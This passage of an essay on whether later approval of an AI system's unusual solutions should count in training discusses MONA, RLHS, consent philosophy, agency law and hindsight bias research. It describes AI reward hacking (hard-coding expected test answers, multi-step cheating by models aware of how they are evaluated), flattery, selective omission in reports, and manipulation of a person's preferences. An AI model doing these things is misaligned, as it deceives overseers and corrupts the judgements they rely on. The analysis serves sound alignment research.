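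The loss is also smaller for solutions produced in a single step. MONA allows immediate rewards, and in the test-writing task the agent earned one by having its program run. Similarly, a laboratory could reward a multiplexer program for giving the right output on every possible input, however strange its rules looked. Move 37 is a harder case because any advantage it had over the alternatives emerged many moves later.

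When a solution's benefits take longer to appear, more informative foresight might recover some of the loss. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a paper about training language agents, mentions a method called WMA, which predicts the change each possible action would cause before choosing one. WMA's developers found that scoring the predicted next state worked better than scoring the action alone. An overseer might likewise judge a step better after seeing a forecast of its immediate effect. That would still be foresight approval, but an overseer who relies on a forecast they can't follow is in the same position as the person consulting the prediction market.

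A second limitation of MONA is that it does not prevent a single bad step that looks good. In the test-writing task, the agent could look at the tests and write a program that lists the expected answers. A chatbot can do something similar in one reply by telling people what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues think such cases are usually easier to detect than tricks spread over many steps, though they call this a pragmatic argument and don't offer a proof.

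Letting the agent explain itself makes this problem worse, because the explanation becomes part of what training rewards. Ignoring outcomes doesn't prevent this, since the agent can mislead the overseer before any outcome exists. An overseer who forbids explanations avoids being misled this way but will reject more good ideas, including some that one honest sentence would have made clear.

Designers also have to decide how much counts as one step. An agent could fit an entire scheme into a step that covers a week of work, but if each step is a single keystroke, the overseer may have no idea what it is for. In a version of the camera game where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead because the trick took longer to set up. Designers of real systems won't know how long the shortest dangerous trick takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

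Because of these costs, the team advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking. That judgement may be out of date. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes deployed models that reason about how they are being evaluated and then cheat in several steps. This strengthens the case for MONA, although developers who can still catch such cheating might reasonably prefer to keep the performance they would lose by using it.

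These arguments are about what an agent should learn from. Whether a finished solution is legitimate is a separate question. A laboratory could train an agent only on approval given before the outcome and still let its engineers change their minds about a design after studying it.

In practice the two questions are hard to separate. If developers keep the agents whose results they come to admire and retrain the others, outcomes still influence training, only more slowly. A designer's change of mind about one solution does little harm, but developers who regularly choose agents this way may keep some that are good mainly at producing results people come to admire.

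### MONA against hindsight simulation

MONA and RLHS, the method that trains chatbots on ratings given after a simulated outcome, seem to take opposite approaches. Liang and colleagues designed RLHS so that evaluators don't have to predict outcomes, because an AI system can distort their predictions. With MONA, Farquhar and colleagues want evaluators to rely only on foresight, because an AI system can distort the outcomes themselves. They describe RLHS as a remedy for flattery, which an AI system can carry out in a single step, and argue that for future superhuman systems it would be safer to keep to foresight and deal with flattery by other means.

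Both sets of experiments can be right, because the worse signal came early in one task and late in the other. In the shopping task, a false promise pleased customers only until they saw what they had bought, so the early signal was bad and the late one was good. In the loan task, the late signal was bad because the scores rewarded discrimination. The early signal was far from perfect, but it gave the agent no reason to hide anything in the summary.

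MONA would not have stopped the chatbots from learning to lie. They were trained on immediate ratings, so they were already learning from approval given before the outcome, and the lie took place within one conversation. Hindsight would have failed on the loans too. An evaluator who saw the outcomes would have compared an agent that was right nearly every time with one that was right 70% of the time, and would probably have preferred the more accurate one, which discriminated.

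The tasks also differ in what the system could influence. The chatbot could affect what a customer bought but not what the product was like. In the loan task, the summary directly shaped the decision that produced the score. Liang and colleagues recognise that their method may need to change for processes with several stages, where causes and effects are harder to trace. MONA was designed for such processes.

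Rewarding a system for outcomes is least dangerous when the system can't affect them. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training models to forecast events that have already happened, using only information from before each event. The reward depends entirely on the outcome, but a forecast can't change a past event, so the model can't earn reward by arranging the outcome. Most useful agents lack this safeguard because people want them to affect the world.

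The shopping results are also weaker evidence against foresight than they look. The customers' early approval was misleading because they lacked information that an overseer could have had before any purchase. An overseer with the table of product features would have marked down the false promise at once. Farquhar and colleagues suggest roughly this when they propose handling single bad steps with better oversight. This approach works when somebody can look up the missing fact. But nobody could have looked up the value of move 37 in 2016, so an overseer who wanted to reward moves like it would have had to learn from how games turned out.

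Neither paper offers a tested answer for a system that can both mislead its overseer now and influence how its success is measured later. A fair comparison would need a task that allows both, such as one where an agent advises a company on a project, does part of the work and then helps write the report on how it went.

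## The case for setting conditions on later approval

A laboratory has to count some later approval to train its systems to find moves like move 37, but counting all of it would reward them for producing pleasing explanations. A middle position is to count a designer's change of mind only if it came about in the right way. Philosophers and lawyers worked on a similar problem long before AI systems existed, because people often act for others without permission and hope for approval afterwards.

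### Consent after the fact

In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin asked when it is acceptable to restrict someone's liberty for their own good. Children are the easiest case, since they can't yet judge many of their own interests. Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a "wager" that the child will later see the wisdom of those restrictions. Parents are therefore supposed to impose only what the child will come to welcome.

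For adults, Dworkin relied more on what rational people would agree to beforehand, as a kind of insurance against their own weaknesses. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind. The crew could rightly disregard his new wishes, because those were what he had wanted protection from. A designer could likewise rule out in advance any solution that turns off a safety alarm, however good the reasons for it sound later.

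In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) tried to justify paternalism by the consent people actually give. Van De Veer (1979) quotes the main conditions in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*. The person must have explicitly consented beforehand, consent afterwards, or at least be disposed to consent when asked or when given relevant information. This disposition resembles the condition "if they understood" in the definition of reward hacking.

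The obvious problem with later consent is that the act itself might produce it. Carter added a further condition, and Van De Veer compares part of it with an example of brainwashing. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into consenting to what has already happened to them. Their consent is worthless because the scientist bypassed their reasoning, not because it came afterwards. Chwang points out that brainwashing people into consenting beforehand would be just as bad. By contrast, if a stranger pulls someone back from an unsafe bridge, that person can still think clearly about whether they mind.

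Discounting any approval that the act helped to cause would be simpler but too strict. Parents restrict their children and also teach them the values by which they later approve of the restrictions, and most people think this is fine within limits. Chwang leaves open exactly where those limits are. An explanation also helps to cause the approval that follows it, so a designer who discounted all such approval could never learn from an explanation.

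Chwang also distinguishes consenting to something from being glad that it happened. Suppose a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad about the outcome and still demand compensation for the bag. Similarly, a designer can be delighted with a result and still object to how the AI system got it, for example if it read a colleague's private messages.

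Other philosophers deny that later approval can be consent. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, endorses their argument that consent gives somebody permission, so it has to come before the act. If a thief takes a bicycle and the owner later approves, the thief still stole it. Rights would offer little protection if people could violate them and then wait to see whether the victim approved.

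Chwang answers that an act can be permissible because the person doing it reasonably expects later consent, much as a bank lends money because it expects repayment. This works fairly well for a rescue. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* even treats pulling someone off an unsafe bridge as justified if that person later condemns it, so long as the rescuer didn't know they would. The principle is dangerous when applied to an AI system that is good at persuading people, because such a system could reasonably expect consent to almost anything.

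Gunderson's side therefore seems right about permission. A designer's later approval can't show that an AI system was entitled to take a step at the time. But it may still be evidence about whether the solution serves the designer's purpose, and therefore about whether to keep using it.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Later approval can be poor evidence even when it is sincere and well informed. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, considers a fourteen-year-old who is deciding whether to conceive a child. She knows she would love the child and be glad to have had it, and concludes she should conceive now. Harman considers this clearly bad reasoning, because the girl should wait until she is better prepared. Yet people reason this way all the time, often sensibly. Harman once chose to work on a paper instead of seeing a film because she would be glad of it the next day.

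Harman sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If I do this, I will later prefer to have done it, and that preference will be reasonable and not due to misleading evidence.
2. If I will reasonably prefer something later, when I am no worse at knowing or evaluating the facts, I should prefer it now.
3. So I should now prefer to do this.
4. So I should do it.

Harman rejects the second step, a principle she calls "Reflection for Desires". It seems plausible because a similar principle may hold for beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth stays the same, so it makes sense to treat a better-informed future self as an expert. But reasonable preferences can depend on whom a person loves, and that changes. The young mother can admit her life would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably not wish she had, because then her child wouldn't exist. She doesn't have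 that reason before she conceives, because there is no child for her to love.

The mother's case is a problem for anyone who trusts approval simply because the person giving it now knows more. She may understand her situation perfectly, but her attachment makes her later preference a bad guide to the original decision, and more information won't remove that attachment.

A designer's attachment to a machine's solution is surely weaker than a parent's love, and Harman doesn't discuss engineers. Still, an engineer who has spent two years building a product around a strange design may have grown fond of it, or may not want to imagine having had a different career. Either way, their approval reflects what happened after the choice more than the design's merits.

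If the girl waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Since she would be glad either way, she can't use her gladness to judge which choice is better. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would make the whole family worse off, but Mary would be more glad of that child than she would ever be of a prudent decision not to have one.

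An explanation can similarly manufacture approval if it would have persuaded the designer whether or not the solution was sound. If the system could have persuaded a designer to admire either of two opposite designs, the designer's approval isn't much evidence for the one it presented.

Harman accepts this kind of reasoning in some cases. She would be glad she had worked on the paper because it really was the better choice. She argues that future gladness is usually a good reason to think a choice is right, unless something defeats it. Her partial list of defeaters includes attachment and misleading evidence, as when someone sets off on an expedition that will wrongly convince them they have made a great discovery. On this view, a designer's later approval should count to the extent that the solution's merits caused it.

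### When a principal adopts an unauthorised act

Lawyers have a practical rule for approval given afterwards. Suppose a company lets its buyer spend up to £10,000, and the buyer signs a £15,000 contract in the company's name. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent (here, the buyer) has actual authority if they reasonably believe, based on what the principal (the company) has communicated, that the principal wants them to act in this way. The buyer had no such belief about the extra £5,000.

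The company can still adopt the contract by ratifying it. The American Law Institute defines ratification as affirming someone else's earlier act, which then takes effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". Approval can therefore be retroactive in law, although Gunderson and others deny that consent can be. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because ratification mainly determines who is bound by a deal. A company can ratify the contract and still think the buyer behaved badly.

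A principal generally isn't bound if they ratified without knowing the material facts and didn't realise any were missing. If the buyer praised the price but left out that the contract renews automatically for five years, the company usually wouldn't be bound by its approval. A principal who knows that facts are missing and ratifies anyway may have accepted the risk. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for American federal courts, requires a conscious decision to approve, made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

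The Restatement has a related rule for conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty, such as buying from a firm that the agent secretly owns. As Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* explains, the principal's consent excuses this conduct only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses the material facts. The agent must disclose these facts even if the principal doesn't ask, including any that the agent should have known would reasonably affect the principal's judgement.

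This seems a good model for an AI system trained to win approval, since it too has something to gain from the answer. The comparison is weak on enforcement, because a human agent who hides a fact risks a lawsuit and an AI system does not. People therefore need other ways to check what the system left out.

### An AI system that changes its judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that can change what people want. By contrast, when a company ratifies a contract, its lawyers can usually assume that the buyer hasn't changed what the company wants. In the paper's model, the reward for a step is R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ), where s is the state of the world, a is the AI system's action and θ is the person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. Because the system's actions can change θ, designers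 have to decide which θ to use when judging those actions.

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't currently believe in conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy material, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob rates being shown the material at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a believer. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to the natural Bob, and the system has three steps.

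| Who judges each step | θ used | Total for showing the material three times |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | θ₀ | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at that step | θₜ | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | θ_H | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Leaving Bob alone scores 0 in every row, so a system that maximises either of the last two totals will convert him. The last row is a form of hindsight approval, and it is the most dangerous because it rewards converting Bob even if the system has only one step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles it, since people judge each answer after it has had a chance to influence them. This may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

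Always using the original Bob's judgement doesn't solve the problem. If the designers happen to record his preferences while he is a believer, the system will convert him again whenever he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

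They compare eight objectives and find faults in all of them. The most cautious allows only behaviour that every state of mind the person could reach would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

Here π is the system's way of behaving, π₀ is doing nothing, and EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by θ. For Bob, only doing nothing meets the condition. The condition protects him, but in many settings it would also rule out useful teaching or therapy that a person dislikes at first.

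Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a change people would welcome. For example, the system might offer a child piano lessons, which the child hates at first and later loves. The numbers could be exactly the same as in Bob's case, yet most parents would be pleased. Whether the later approval should count depends on how it came about, which the numbers don't represent.

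Two training methods from 2025 each deal with part of Bob's problem. RLHS, which uses ratings given after a simulated outcome, can correct Bob's false beliefs but doesn't settle which version of Bob should judge. Under MONA, which uses only approval given in advance, the natural Bob could refuse the first step and so never become a believer. But if Bob were already a believer when training began, he would approve of more conspiracy material.

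### A mobile library and four conditions

Suppose a county library service runs a van that lends books in 24 villages and visits each every three weeks. The service's published aim is to reach people who can't easily get to a library. The manager asks an AI system for a timetable that increases monthly loans without costing more. The system proposes dropping the six most remote villages and visiting the other 18 every two weeks.

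The manager assumes this is a mistake. The system explains that people forget about the van when it comes so rarely, and that long drives to quiet villages waste time. After a three-month trial, loans rise from 4,000 to 5,000 a month, and the manager calls the timetable brilliant. Four conditions help decide how much weight to give this new verdict.

**The system discloses unwelcome facts too.** An agent has this duty under the law of ratification. The system should report anything it knows that could reasonably change the manager's mind, without waiting to be asked. Here, it should mention that its total includes renewals, and that readers renew more often when the van comes more often. Renewals rose from 1,000 to 1,700, while new loans rose only from 3,000 to 3,300. The total therefore rose by 25% but new loans by only 10%, even though everything in the system's first explanation may have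 been true. The system should also mention that 60 regular borrowers live in the villages it dropped.

**The approval doesn't depend on the AI system's own account.** Disclosure isn't enough, because the manager can't tell from the system's report what it leaves out. A clerk therefore counts the loans in the library's own records and confirms the figures. The clerk also learns that new loans rose by 4% over the same months in a neighbouring county that kept its old timetable. If the van's loans would have risen by the same percentage anyway, that accounts for 120 of the 300 extra loans, leaving about 180. The clerk then phones the 60 borrowers and finds that 35 of them, most of whom don't drive, have stopped borrowing.

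The manager can still use the system's explanation to decide what to check. If people do forget a van that comes rarely, some lapsed borrowers should have returned in the villages with more frequent visits, and the clerk can look for them.

**The designer stated the standard beforehand or acknowledges that it has changed.** Harman's young mother and Carroll's Bob both approve later by a standard they didn't have at the start. After watching the loan total for three months, the manager now thinks a busy van is better than one that reaches remote places. The timetable is a modest success by that new standard but a failure by the published aim, because it lost 35 of the people the van was meant for.

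The manager may be right that the old aim was poor. If so, the manager should say openly that the aim has changed, and the county council, which set the old aim, should decide whether to accept the new one. It would be wrong to announce that the system had found a better way to achieve the original aim.

**Refusal remains possible.** Dworkin thought people had most reason to accept protection from their own choices when those choices were dangerous and hard to reverse, and he suggested an enforced waiting period for some of them. In the library's case, the manager kept the parking permits for all 24 villages during the trial, so going back requires only a new timetable. If the permits had expired, the manager might have approved only because little choice was left.

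A refusal must also end the discussion unless someone offers a new fact. Suppose each new explanation of a bad plan has a 20% chance of persuading the manager, regardless of earlier attempts. The chance that at least one of ten explanations succeeds is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A system that can keep trying until the manager agrees will therefore usually get approval, and that approval is very weak evidence about the plan's quality.

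Given this evidence, the manager keeps the two-week visits for the busiest villages and restores the stops where most of the 35 lost borrowers live. Judged by the published aim, the original timetable was largely an exploit, because it raised the loan total partly through renewals and removed stops that people needed. Visiting busy villages more often was still a good idea. The manager did not separate the good idea from the exploit when first approving the timetable, because they treated the 1,000 extra loans as a single success.

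### The cost of checking

The library had to pay for a clerk's time and keep six parking permits it might not need. Many organisations would skip such work, and for small decisions they would often be right to. In other cases the check is impractical, as with the fusion controller that might have worn out its machine. Strict conditions also lead people to reject good solutions they can't yet verify, and can end in doing nothing, as with the most cautious objective Carroll and colleagues considered.

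A sensible reply is to make the conditions stricter when the stakes are higher and the decision is harder to reverse. Someone choosing a slide layout can accept any explanation they like, because they can change the layout tomorrow. Dworkin put a heavy burden of proof on authorities who want to restrict people for their own good. Designers could likewise expect more evidence from anyone who wants to rely on a change of mind, particularly if a mistake would harm other people.

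Checking sometimes takes little effort, too. The team that tested an evolved multiplexer program on every possible input had stated the standard in advance, needed no explanation from the system, and could have thrown the program away.

Even with this reply, a laboratory that applies the conditions will sometimes lose a good idea or adopt it late. But failing a condition only means that the approval is weak evidence, not that the solution is an exploit, so the laboratory can keep the design and look again when a check becomes available.

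### No neutral explanation

Anyone who explains something has to choose which facts to include and which to put first. The clerk's account of 35 people losing their library is as moving in its way as the system's account of a busy van. Disclosing everything doesn't help much either, since a system could bury the renewals on page 300 of a truthful report. If no explanation is neutral, the first two conditions may seem impossible to meet.

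The conditions require that the designer would probably have withheld approval if the solution had been bad. Even a slanted account can meet that standard if someone has checked the facts that matter. The objection about framing also applies to approval given beforehand, because an overseer judging a proposed step has to rely on someone's description of it. Framing is therefore a reason for care whenever approval is given, not a special reason to ignore later approval. Chwang usually defends later consent this way, and the defense works here too.

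Designers can also limit the effect of framing by choosing their questions before they read the system's explanation. The manager could have written down beforehand that losing more than 20 regular borrowers would be unacceptable, and asked the clerk to check the number. That number would have been the same even if a charming explanation had affected the manager's mood.

This works for the manager because people who run libraries know roughly what can go wrong with a timetable. A designer looking at an unfamiliar kind of machine may not know which questions to ask, and the system may be better than the designer at identifying which facts would change the verdict. I think the objection is right about such cases, or at least nobody has a full answer to it. These cases need checks that don't require much understanding of the design, such as a replication or an exhaustive test. If no such check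 exists, the designer's approval mostly shows that the explanation was convincing.

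## How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

An engineer who sees a strange design succeed usually thinks better of it. She may have learned that the design is sound, or the success may have raised her opinion of a design that is no better than it looked before. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to separate these effects by giving people the same facts and telling only some of them the outcome.

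### What people think they would have predicted

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened than it seemed beforehand. Most research on it goes back to Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a paper from 1975. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, so three of these four groups believed something false. These were the average estimates of the English-speaking students:

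| Outcome | Estimate from students who didn't know the outcome | Estimate from students who believed this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a treaty | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a treaty | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, which gave 24 such comparisons. Learning an outcome raised its estimated chance in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts students considered relevant. For example, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8 on a seven-point scale of relevance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

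These changes can be justified. Fischhoff points out that someone who had seen four identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, could properly raise their estimate of the chance of a Gurkha victory from 50% to 60% after the Gurkhas won a fifth.

He therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, students had to guess how people who didn't know the outcome had answered. Students who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than students who didn't. These are clearly mistakes, because what an uninformed person would say doesn't depend on who won the war.

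People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, if the same people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A designer who dismissed a solution as a bug might remember having kept an open mind. If so, the designer won't notice the reversal and has no reason to ask what caused it.

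The average effect is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it do. An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was larger for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories, so it may be somewhat smaller than these averages for design judgements.

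Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's own work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons. The bias is probably real, since many studies have found it with other materials, but it may not distort every judgement by the same amount.

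### A good result and a good decision

Outcome bias instead affects judgements of how good a decision was. Lewis and Simmons (2020) describe it as pervasive, with people thinking poorly of wise decisions that end badly and well of unwise ones that end well.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision. They asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions, some of which were identical except for the result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of this study with 692 people online. Participants read about a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician chose the operation. Half the participants then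 read that it had succeeded, and half that it had failed.

Participants rated a medical decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure, on a scale from −3 to 3. The effect was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had decided and 1.10 when the physician had, much larger than the usual hindsight effect. Participants had already read that the risk was 8%, so they learned nothing new about it from the result.

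Most participants said the outcome should count when judging the decision. But even the 44 who said it shouldn't rated the decision 1.71 on average after a success and 0.96 after a failure. The group is small, but the difference suggests that rejecting the use of outcomes in principle doesn't stop people from using them.

The replication used only one scenario. Neither experiment included people who heard no outcome, so the gap could come from success making a decision look better, failure making it look worse, or both. The experiments didn't measure how much comes from success, which matters to anyone worried that designers approve too much.

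### Surprises that people can explain

A very unexpected outcome, such as a surprising success, may weaken hindsight bias, perhaps because people remember being surprised. It may even reverse the bias, so that people think the event was less predictable than they would have said beforehand. These effects seem to last only while the outcome remains puzzling. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews several studies in which surprising outcomes increased the bias, but only when people found a coherent explanation that resolved the surprise.

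Fischhoff found that the less likely an outcome seemed beforehand, the more a report of it changed people's estimates. This is consistent with the later work, because his passages contained enough material to explain any of the four outcomes. A student could attribute a reported Gurkha victory to the soldiers' bravery and the mountains, or a reported defeat to their small numbers.

Roese and Vohs call this process sensemaking. People fit what they know into a story that leads to the actual result, and the better the story, the more inevitable the result seems. They also tend to stop at the first explanation that works. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people can see that the future has many possible causes and effects, but look for a single cause when they explain the past, and so underestimate chance.

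Hearing why a strange solution worked helps a designer make sense of its success, which can make that success seem inevitable. If the explanation is true, some of the designer's new confidence is justified. But a false explanation could make the success seem just as inevitable. Kasparov's team, for example, found a deep purpose in a chess move that came from a bug.

Hindsight bias depends on how easily explanations come to mind as well as on their content. In several experiments, people who had to produce two explanations for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who had to produce ten. Ten reasons are hard to think of, and participants seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the outcome hadn't been so predictable. The effect disappeared when experimenters encouraged them to attribute the difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting. A designer who receives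 one fluent explanation doesn't have to think of reasons, and may mistake the ease of following the explanation for evidence that it is right.

### Inventions that look obvious afterwards

An invention qualifies for an American patent only if it would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Jurors who decide whether an invention was obvious already know the inventor's solution.

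Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested how much knowing the solution affects judgements of obviousness. Participants read about existing technology and a problem, and said whether a solution would have been obvious. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual instruction, and the patented solution was a ball with the finger positions marked on it. The other was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste, and the solution was to put salt in the plastic. According to Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious After All*, 24% of participants who hadn't seen the baseball solution thought a solution would be obvious, compared with 76% of those who had. For the lure, the figures were 23% and 59%.

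People who called an invention obvious after seeing it were more confident than people who called it obvious before seeing it, as the patent lawyer Peter Zura notes in *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006).

Lunney and Johnson object that Mandel's two groups answered different questions. One group judged whether any solution would be obvious, and the other judged whether a particular solution was. Someone who can't think of a way to teach pitching will probably say that no solution is obvious, but may reasonably change their mind when they see a ball with finger marks. The participants also had only about a page of information, whereas a real jury would hear from both sides about how hard the work had been.

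When Lunney and Johnson ran a similar study about a toothbrush, the share of participants who thought a solution obvious rose from 48% to 70% after seeing the answer. They accept that seeing the answer makes a difference, but not that the difference must be a bias. To show bias, a researcher would need to know how obvious the invention really was, and judges disagreed about both of Mandel's inventions when the patents went to court. This is a good objection, because Fischhoff could compare his informed students with what uninformed students actually said, but nobody has a comparable measure of true obviousness.

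If these results carry over to AI, hindsight bias would reduce the credit a system gets for novelty. A designer who has just learned how an odd circuit works may decide that any competent engineer would have thought of it. Outcome bias favours the system, because a successful test makes the choice of that circuit look wiser. The two biases don't cancel out, since the first affects judgements of originality and the second affects judgements of quality. A designer could wrongly conclude that a mediocre circuit was both obvious and excellent. Outcome bias is the bigger problem when deciding whether a solution is legitimate, because a legitimate solution doesn't have to be original.

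Hindsight bias matters more once somebody discovers an exploit. The loophole then looks like something the designer should have seen, and outsiders may blame the designer for missing it even though it was much harder to spot in advance. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who felt in control of a failure tend to say they couldn't have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew all along. The designer may therefore be tempted to deny that the loophole was foreseeable, and neither the designer's account nor an outsider's is reliable evidence of how visible it was.

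### Ten mild weeks and one hot one

An outcome can be good evidence, but according to Roese and Vohs, that depends on what a person uses it for. A physician should use today's X-ray to treat a patient today, but shouldn't expect a colleague to have known last year what only this X-ray shows. Similarly, a designer can use a successful trial to decide whether to keep a solution, but not to judge whether approving it before the trial was reasonable.

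The trial still has to receive the right weight. Suppose an AI system redesigns a factory's cooling in a way that the engineer distrusts. From experience, she thinks that one in five such designs is sound. A sound design gets through a mild week without trouble 90% of the time, and an unsound one does so 60% of the time. If the factory has one good week, the chance that the design is sound becomes

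(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

The engineer has learned something, but the design is probably still unsound. If she now calls it brilliant, she is treating a lucky week as proof that the method is sound.

Ten good weeks would raise the figure to about 94% if each week were an independent test of the design, but the weeks may not be independent. If the flaw appears only in hot weather, an unsound design that survives one mild week will probably survive nine more, so ten mild weeks provide little more evidence than one.

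A week of extreme heat would tell her more. Suppose that a sound design still copes 90% of the time but an unsound one only 5% of the time. One good week in the heat raises the chance that the design is sound from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 82%

In both cases the engineer sees a factory that stays cool for a week. The second success is much better evidence because an unsound design would probably have failed. If a bad solution would have succeeded just as often, success is no evidence that the solution is good, however impressive it looks. For example, the agent that learned to hallucinate in NetHack passed a test that couldn't distinguish the real Oracle from a monster that looked like it.

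People seem to give single results too much weight when they predict what will happen next. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that people who knew the first result of a scientific experiment were too ready to expect the same result again. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 people and an effect of 0.40. An engineer who has seen one good week may likewise be too ready to expect more good weeks.

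### How far this applies to people who build AI

None of these experiments tested AI designers. The shoppers in the RLHS study are a fairly close comparison, but much of the change in their ratings was legitimate learning about what they had bought.

Designers know the field and can rerun a test or inspect the system, which could help them, whereas Fischhoff's students had only 150 words to rely on. But it is unclear whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Roese and Vohs report that Guilbault's team, using a stricter definition of expertise, found no such relation. Physicians show the bias when they judge diagnoses.

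Patent officials may be the closest professional comparison, since some are trained engineers who judge new designs. Mandel compared patent office and court decisions in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016) and found some possible support for the idea that technical training slightly reduces hindsight bias. These were real cases, so the two groups may have judged different inventions. Unlike patent officials, designers also have a stake in their own projects, and they may find it especially hard to judge a success objectively when it reflects well on them.

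A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show engineers the same AI-generated design and its chance of failing a trial, then tell one group that the trial succeeded, a second that it failed, and a third nothing about the result. If the first group rated the decision to run the design more highly than the third, knowing about the success would have improved their opinion, because both groups knew the same odds.

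Knowing the outcome can bias a judgement and still improve it. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß, Kreis and colleagues found that people who learned facts about some objects misremembered their earlier estimates but made better estimates for new objects. Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009), in *Hindsight bias redefined*, found that judgements made in hindsight kept considerable accuracy and that people knew they had been uncertain earlier. A designer who has seen a solution succeed probably judges it better on average but overrates how much the success proved.

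### Hiding the result

Telling people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. When Fischhoff asked students to ignore the outcome, they still overestimated by 9.2 points, not significantly less than the 10.8 points without that instruction. Mandel's mock jurors did no better after instructions that warned them about the bias, and Fischhoff's retrospective *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. In Guilbault's analysis, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than other studies.

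Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, physicians who gave a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who didn't, but still showed some. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for only two or three alternatives, because someone who struggles to think of a tenth may conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable. An engineer could write down two ways an unsound design might have produced the same good week. This would also suggest what to test next.

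Aiyer and colleagues cite work on outcome bias by Sezer and others, in which people relied less on results when they had first considered the decision-maker's intentions. This approach may be hard to apply to an AI system, because the designer often can't observe its reasons.

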